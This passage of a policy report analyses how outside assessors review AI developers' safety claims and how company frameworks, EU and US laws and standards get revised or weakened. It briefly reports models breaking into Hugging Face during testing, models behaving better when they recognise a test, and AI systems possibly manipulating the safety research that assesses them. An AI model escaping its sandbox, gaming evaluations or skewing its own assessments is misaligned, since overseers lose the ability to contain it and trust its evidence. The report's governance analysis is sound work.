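METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but it relied on other evidence. It had run its own tests, and during months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating an important field of research. Much of this evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. A developer can therefore be right that its model is safe without having shown it. If a policy asks for a "strong argument", as Anthropic's now does for the industry, an assessor should conclude that such a developer hasn't met the standard.

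The disagreement was more serious in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This matters because, under Anthropic's policy, the company's own conclusion about automated research helps determine whether outside review is required.

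### Scoring the documents

Researchers without special access can assess what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a score on every criterion, along with quotations, the reasoning behind the score and suggestions for improvement.

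Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: the safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
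| Analysis: how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |

Governance has the largest gap, and companies could close much of it by copying each other. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, a familiar practice in other industries. Copying would help less with analysis, because even the best frameworks are weak. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

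These scores partly measure how specific a framework is. Stelling and colleagues criticise thresholds that use words such as "severe" without measurable criteria, and commitments to act that use phrases such as "as appropriate". A company that deliberately relies on general principles will therefore tend to score badly. That is reasonable if the aim is accountability, since outsiders can't hold a company to "as appropriate", but a low score doesn't show that the company's safeguards are worse. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

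The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The evidence included benchmark results, safety incidents and a survey that five of the companies answered.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
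| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

A high score for a company's document is weak evidence that the company behaves well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match what companies do, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Anthropic, which led both rankings, also left its filters off for contractors.

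Grades that take conduct into account can also miss problems. The Institute credited OpenAI with a broad set of tests, but a month after the Institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. The Institute had also recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use earlier, which was closer to the problem.

Testers can also check safeguards by attacking the models directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the safeguards of four companies' models under identical conditions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, while testers broke Google's and xAI's cheaply, even though the Institute's experts had graded Google DeepMind's framework well above xAI's. Such tests cover only one kind of safeguard at one moment, but they measure how well it resists attack, which no one can learn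 from reading a framework.

A document's score is more useful for judging what outsiders could later hold the company to. This matters in California, where a large developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework.

### When the evidence comes from the company

Assessors depend on developers for most of their evidence. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to run a small number of tests. It relied mainly on its own knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. METR was not paid, which removes one conflict of interest, but a developer that disliked a reviewer's conclusions could still offer less access next time.

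One answer is to give assessors much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), says that the team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Under the older terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have blocked their review, though it made no redactions.

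METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and list, in general terms, the evidence it had to leave out. Readers must therefore trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic. This is an improvement because METR has less reason to want a favourable answer, but readers still can't check that answer themselves.

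Having one assessor examine several companies may also help. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. An assessor in this position can compare what each company provides, and a company that shares much less than its rivals has to explain why.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) want safety claims to be reproducible. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, they describe an "evidential inversion", where the claims that matter most are often the hardest to check. Anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition test, but when a company announces that outside experts found that its model gave no dangerous help with weapons, it almost never publishes the experts' protocol or the reasons for its threshold.

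Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to make authors list each safety claim in a paper, its scope, and the material needed to evaluate it. Authors would normally publish that material. If publishing it would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine it instead, and the authors could make a strong but qualified claim. If even confidential review were impossible, the authors could mention the result as background but not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

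Vishwarupe and colleagues say that working tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, as in the example above, may be too sensitive even for confidential review. Under the last rule, a developer that kept all its evidence secret for this reason could not offer it in a NeurIPS paper as grounds for release. The burden of secrecy rightly falls on the developer, much as an offshore operator had to satisfy the regulator before running its platform.

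However, a conference can enforce this only on the papers it publishes, and companies put most of their safety claims on their own websites. A regulator could apply the same rule there by treating any claim that outsiders can't examine as unproven. Reproducibility is also a limited check, because if a model recognises a test and behaves better as a result, everyone who reruns the test will get the same misleading result.

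The developer may come to depend on the model for evidence. Anthropic's August Risk Report includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment, and the company warns in its policy that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind such assessments while being capable of manipulating it. Even an outside assessor with full access to the company's analysis would then be relying on evidence the model could have manipulated. To avoid this, the assessor would need original records and tests that the model had no part in producing.

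## How are safety frameworks, standards and laws revised?

When an assessor finds that a safeguard has stopped working, somebody still has to change the document that requires it. A few executives and directors can change a company's safety framework within weeks. Changing a European technical standard takes the agreement of national bodies from more than thirty countries, and postponing a deadline in the AI Act takes new legislation.

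### Company frameworks

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which means the Trust can advise on changes but not veto them. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and list the differences in a changelog. It doesn't promise a minimum notice period, so outsiders may first see a change on the day it takes effect.

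According to its dated list of versions, Anthropic took 392 days to replace its first policy, but after the rewrite of February 2026 it published amendments at intervals of 37, 27, 27 and 43 days. Larger changes take longer than the dates suggest, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year.

Anthropic publishes most of its smaller amendments with a redline, a copy that marks every insertion and deletion. This is particularly useful for a change like the insider exclusion of May 2025, which Anthropic made by amending a footnote. The list has no redline for either of the two big rewrites. A redline of either would have been mostly crossed-out text, but readers were also most likely to miss something in those versions.

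A changelog is less reliable than a redline because the company decides what to mention and how to describe it. One of the twelve changelog entries in OpenAI's 2025 framework says that OpenAI will "clarify our focus on marginal risk" and outline how it would maintain responsible safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says more plainly that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI also stopped requiring tests on fine-tuned versions of a model unless it planned to release the weights. The changelog left this out, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out at the time.

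At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. The company promises to "review and potentially update" the framework at least once a year. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates the first version to 18 December 2023, so the first revision came about 16 months later. The next yearly review was due by April 2026. OpenAI may have carried it out and changed nothing, but it never promised to publish the result, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

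### What California requires of a revision

Under SB 53, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). These duties matter because California can penalise a developer for departing from its own framework, but a developer that wants to drop a safeguard can avoid the penalty by amending the framework first.

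The 30 days start when the developer changes its framework, so the public may get the explanation too late to object. A developer could weaken its framework, release a model eight days later, and publish its reasons 22 days after that. Advance notice would be more useful, at least for changes that remove or weaken a safeguard.

DLA Piper also notes that the law doesn't define "material modification". Anthropic's changelog for version 3.1 shows how this could cause disputes. It describes the amendments as "mostly clarificatory" but says that the new definition of automated research involved "some substantive changes". A developer and the attorney general could both cite wording like this when arguing over whether the developer owed a justification. SB 53's duties cover only the framework that a developer publishes to comply with the law, so Anthropic can amend its voluntary policy without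 giving California a reason, provided that its separate compliance framework stays the same.

The EU's Code of Practice is stricter. Signatories must reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. They must record how and why they changed it, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the updated version within five business days. They don't need the Office's approval for the change, but the Office may still have time to object when it receives the copy.

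### Amending European law

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers that legislators have given it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that would justify a change. The Commission must consult experts from the member states and normally takes public comments for four weeks. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, cannot rewrite the change, but they then have three months to reject it and can extend that period by another three.

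With a draft ready and no objections, the Commission could therefore change the threshold in about four months. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a little more than half in that time. That drop is tolerable for a threshold that already has a wide margin of error. The larger delay has been political, since the Commission still hadn't committed to a change nine months after France and Germany's push for a higher threshold became public.

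The AI Office can update the Code of Practice without a delegated act by organising a new round of drafting. The Code's chairs suggested a review about every two years, which would make the first one due around July 2027. The original drafting is the best guide to how long a revision might take. It began on 30 September 2024 with about a thousand participants and went through three public drafts. The chairs delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. A revision that changed only a few controls could be faster, but any participant could use it to reopen an old grievance.

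The AI Act requires the Commission to check each year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing, and to report on the Act as a whole by August 2029 and every four years after that.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, is the first substantial revision of the AI Act and delayed its duties for high-risk systems. Under the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025, these duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission declared the standards and other support ready, and no later than a fixed date for each type of system. Parliament and the Council removed the link to the Commission's declaration and kept only the fixed dates.

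Fixed dates let companies plan, and they remove an incentive to delay the standards. The committees that write them include employees of companies that the Act regulates, who could have postponed their employers' duties under the original proposal by working slowly. The drawback is that the duties won't start earlier if the standards are ready early.

### Why European standards are late

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the AI standards by the end of April 2025. They missed that date and later aimed for the end of 2026.

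Much of the delay comes from the way these bodies reach agreement. National standards organisations send experts, often company employees, to a joint committee that drafts the text. The committee is supposed to reach consensus, which means that no important group still firmly opposes the text on a substantial point. Each country holds a public enquiry on the draft for about three months, and the committee works through the comments. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote. The Commission checks the standard against the law before publishing the reference that creates the presumption of conformity.

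The committee also couldn't simply adopt existing international standards on AI, because these mostly describe how an organisation should manage its own risks, while the AI Act requires providers to protect other people's health, safety and rights.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the most delayed standards. Small groups of experts would finish the drafts, and a text that did well at the enquiry stage could skip the formal vote. Skipping the vote saves months but removes the national bodies' second chance to reject a text.

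Consensus accounts for only part of the delay. NIST can revise its password guidance without a vote, but the current edition still took more than two and a half years to go from its first public draft, in December 2022, to the final text. Public comment and redrafting take a long time even when one agency makes the final decision. European standards bodies usually review a finished standard every five years, an interval much better suited to standards for bolts and plugs than to standards for filters against jailbreaks.

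### Amending American law

According to a California Legislature bill analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology sends them recommendations on the definitions every year, starting on 1 January 2027.

The legislature must then pass a bill. Plural's bill-tracking page *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) shows that SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025 and became law on 29 September, 265 days later. If legislators acted on the first recommendations at the same speed, the governor would sign the amendment in late September 2027. Ordinary California statutes take effect the following January, so the new definition would apply about a year after the department recommended it. A two-thirds majority can make an urgent law effective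 immediately.

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, handled this better in one respect. From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute threshold by regulation, without needing a new statute, and if it failed to act, the old figure of 10^26 operations would have stayed in force. But only the legislature could have changed the bill's minimum training cost of $100 million.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that American agencies can generally update a regulation more easily than Congress can amend a statute, and that they usually know more about the subject. However, opponents can challenge a regulation in court on more grounds than a statute. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. It also expects Congress to authorise agencies clearly before they decide questions of great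 economic or political importance. A legislature that wants an agency to keep safeguards current should therefore say so explicitly.

The main federal attempt at an AI reporting rule shows how slow this route can be. On 30 October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from developers and to define, and keep updating, the technical conditions under which they had to report. The department took more than ten months to propose a detailed rule, in September 2024, and hadn't finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

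An expiry clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It can force a review that would otherwise never happen, but it can also let a law lapse because legislators are busy with something else. The US federal law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired after ten years, on 30 September 2025, during a budget dispute that was about to shut down the government. Few members of Congress wanted the protections to end, and Congress revived the law in November.

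| Mechanism | Who decides | Dated example | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment to Anthropic's policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | Version 3.0 to 3.1, February to April 2026 | 37 days between versions |
| Revision of OpenAI's framework | Company leaders, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | First to second version, December 2023 to April 2025 | About 16 months between versions |
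| EU compute threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No change yet; pressure for one by July 2025 | At least nine months without a commitment |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent chairs draft, the Commission and member states assess | Original drafting, September 2024 to July 2025 | Just over nine months |
| Amendment to the AI Act | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025 to move an August 2026 deadline | Under nine months |
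| European harmonised standards | National standards bodies, then the Commission | Requested in May 2023, expected in late 2026 | About three and a half years |
| California statute | Legislature and governor | SB 53, January to September 2025 | 265 days |
| Federal agency rule | The agency, subject to the courts | AI reporting rule, ordered in October 2023 | Over ten months to a proposal, never finished |
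| Executive order | The president | Revocation on 20 January 2025 | Immediate |

The times aren't strictly comparable. The company times are measured from one version to the next, so they include periods when nobody was working on a change. Most of the others start with a formal request or proposal.

### Schedules, incidents and thresholds

A scheduled revision happens on a date set in advance, so nobody has to admit a failure to start it, and critics can prepare for it. But a company can meet a duty to review by deciding that nothing needs to change, and a problem may need fixing before the next scheduled date.

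Incidents create more urgency to revise safety measures than schedules do. Within about six weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff had changed how they isolated and monitored models. OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, but five months after the break-in its official promises didn't appear to have changed.

This order makes sense in an emergency, because nobody should wait for a board meeting before fixing a sandbox vulnerability. The delay afterwards is harder to justify. Until the new controls are in the framework, OpenAI can drop them without amending anything, and outsiders can hold it only to a series of web posts. Incidents also direct attention to whatever has just gone wrong. For example, OpenAI's changes after July did little about biological weapons, because the break-in didn't involve biology.

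Capability thresholds can also prompt revision, ideally before any harm occurs. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. When Astra approached that level in August, the company extended its monitoring first. Axios reported that it was still rewriting the framework.

A threshold tends to trigger revision when impartial drafting is hardest. The company has already paid to train the model and usually wants to release it, and its staff know roughly which safeguards the model can meet. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it. Companies could reduce this pressure by starting revisions at an earlier warning level and publishing new requirements before they have test results for the model that must meet them.

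### The same procedure can remove a safeguard

The rules for amending safety frameworks rarely distinguish between adding a safeguard and removing one, although advocates of flexible frameworks usually have additions in mind, such as a new filter for a new kind of attack. Anthropic's board used the same procedure to exclude more insiders from its security standard in 2025 and to give the Trust more control over outside review in 2026. In version 3.4, Anthropic added a requirement to give public notice whenever it redacts a Risk Report, but it also stopped promising the completely unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance and guaranteed it only to at least 200 employees.

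Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who described the old pause pledge as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Greek story, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can't steer towards the Sirens, and orders them not to release him even if he begs. Anthropic's board, by contrast, could always drop the pledge itself. The pledge would have been much stronger if dropping it had required somebody else's consent.

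Governments have sometimes removed or delayed requirements faster than they created them. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, while the Digital Omnibus postponed some of the Act's main duties in under nine months. The Commerce Department spent over a year on a reporting rule that lost its basis in a day. This difference in speed can be reasonable, since a postponement is simpler to write than a regulation. But it means that opponents of a safeguard may need political advantage for much less time than its supporters do.

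### Making safeguards harder to remove

Publishing reasons is the easiest remedy. Anthropic explained its insider exclusion in the changelog, so critics can dispute its reasoning, but the explanation had no effect on whether the change went ahead. Published reasons constrain a revision more when somebody can reject them. In 1981, American officials rescinded a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Two years later, in a case brought by the insurer State Farm, the Supreme Court held that they hadn't justified the decision, partly because they hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. An agency can still weaken a safety rule after that judgment, but it has to show a court that it considered the alternatives.

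Outside approval is a stronger check. Operators of American nuclear plants have long needed the NRC's approval before making a change that would make their security plans less effective. They can make other changes to the plans without asking, but must report them within two months. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI could still have tightened its monitoring in August without approval, while Anthropic would have needed a regulator's approval before excluding more insiders.

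Anthropic could adopt a weaker version without a new law by requiring the Trust's consent to any amendment that lowers a safeguard. It already lets the Trust approve its choice of outside reviewers. The Trust is part of Anthropic's own structure, so it couldn't replace a regulator, but a veto would be better than consultation.

It can be hard to tell whether a change weakens a framework. When Anthropic redefined its threshold for advanced biological weapons in May 2026, it required more ability from the model but less damage from the weapon, so the new threshold could cover some models that the old one missed and miss some that the old one covered. The same problem arises when a new filter is better than the old one against some attacks and worse against others. Under the nuclear rule, the operator judges whether a change weakens safety and the regulator checks later. That works if inspectors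 can recognise a disguised weakening, but for AI it would be safer to require approval whenever a change's effect is unclear.

Making safeguards hard to remove also has drawbacks. A control can turn out to be useless, as many password rules did, and the developer then wastes effort on it while waiting for permission to stop. Developers may also avoid writing down any safeguard that they can't easily withdraw, and use vague phrases like "as appropriate" instead. Williams and Freund argue that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments on paper that a company won't follow in practice. They are right that such commitments are misleading, and this is a reason to let companies loosen them openly, but the company doesn't have to be the only judge of whether it should.

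Legislators can also allow revision only in the wrong direction. The July text of the FRONTIER Act let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. A safer law would let them lower it through a quick procedure and raise it through a slower one.

Expiry dates are more useful on emergency additions than on whole laws. Under American workplace-safety law, for example, the Labor Department can issue an emergency standard that takes effect immediately, but it is then supposed to complete a permanent one, after public comment, within six months. The Supreme Court blocked one such standard, the department's Covid vaccination-or-testing rule, in January 2022, about ten weeks after it was issued, because the Court thought the department had gone beyond what Congress had authorised. The design would still suit AI companies, which don't need permission from Congress to bind themselves. If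 OpenAI had written its August monitoring rules into the framework as a six-month addition, it would have to decide in public by February 2027 whether to keep them.
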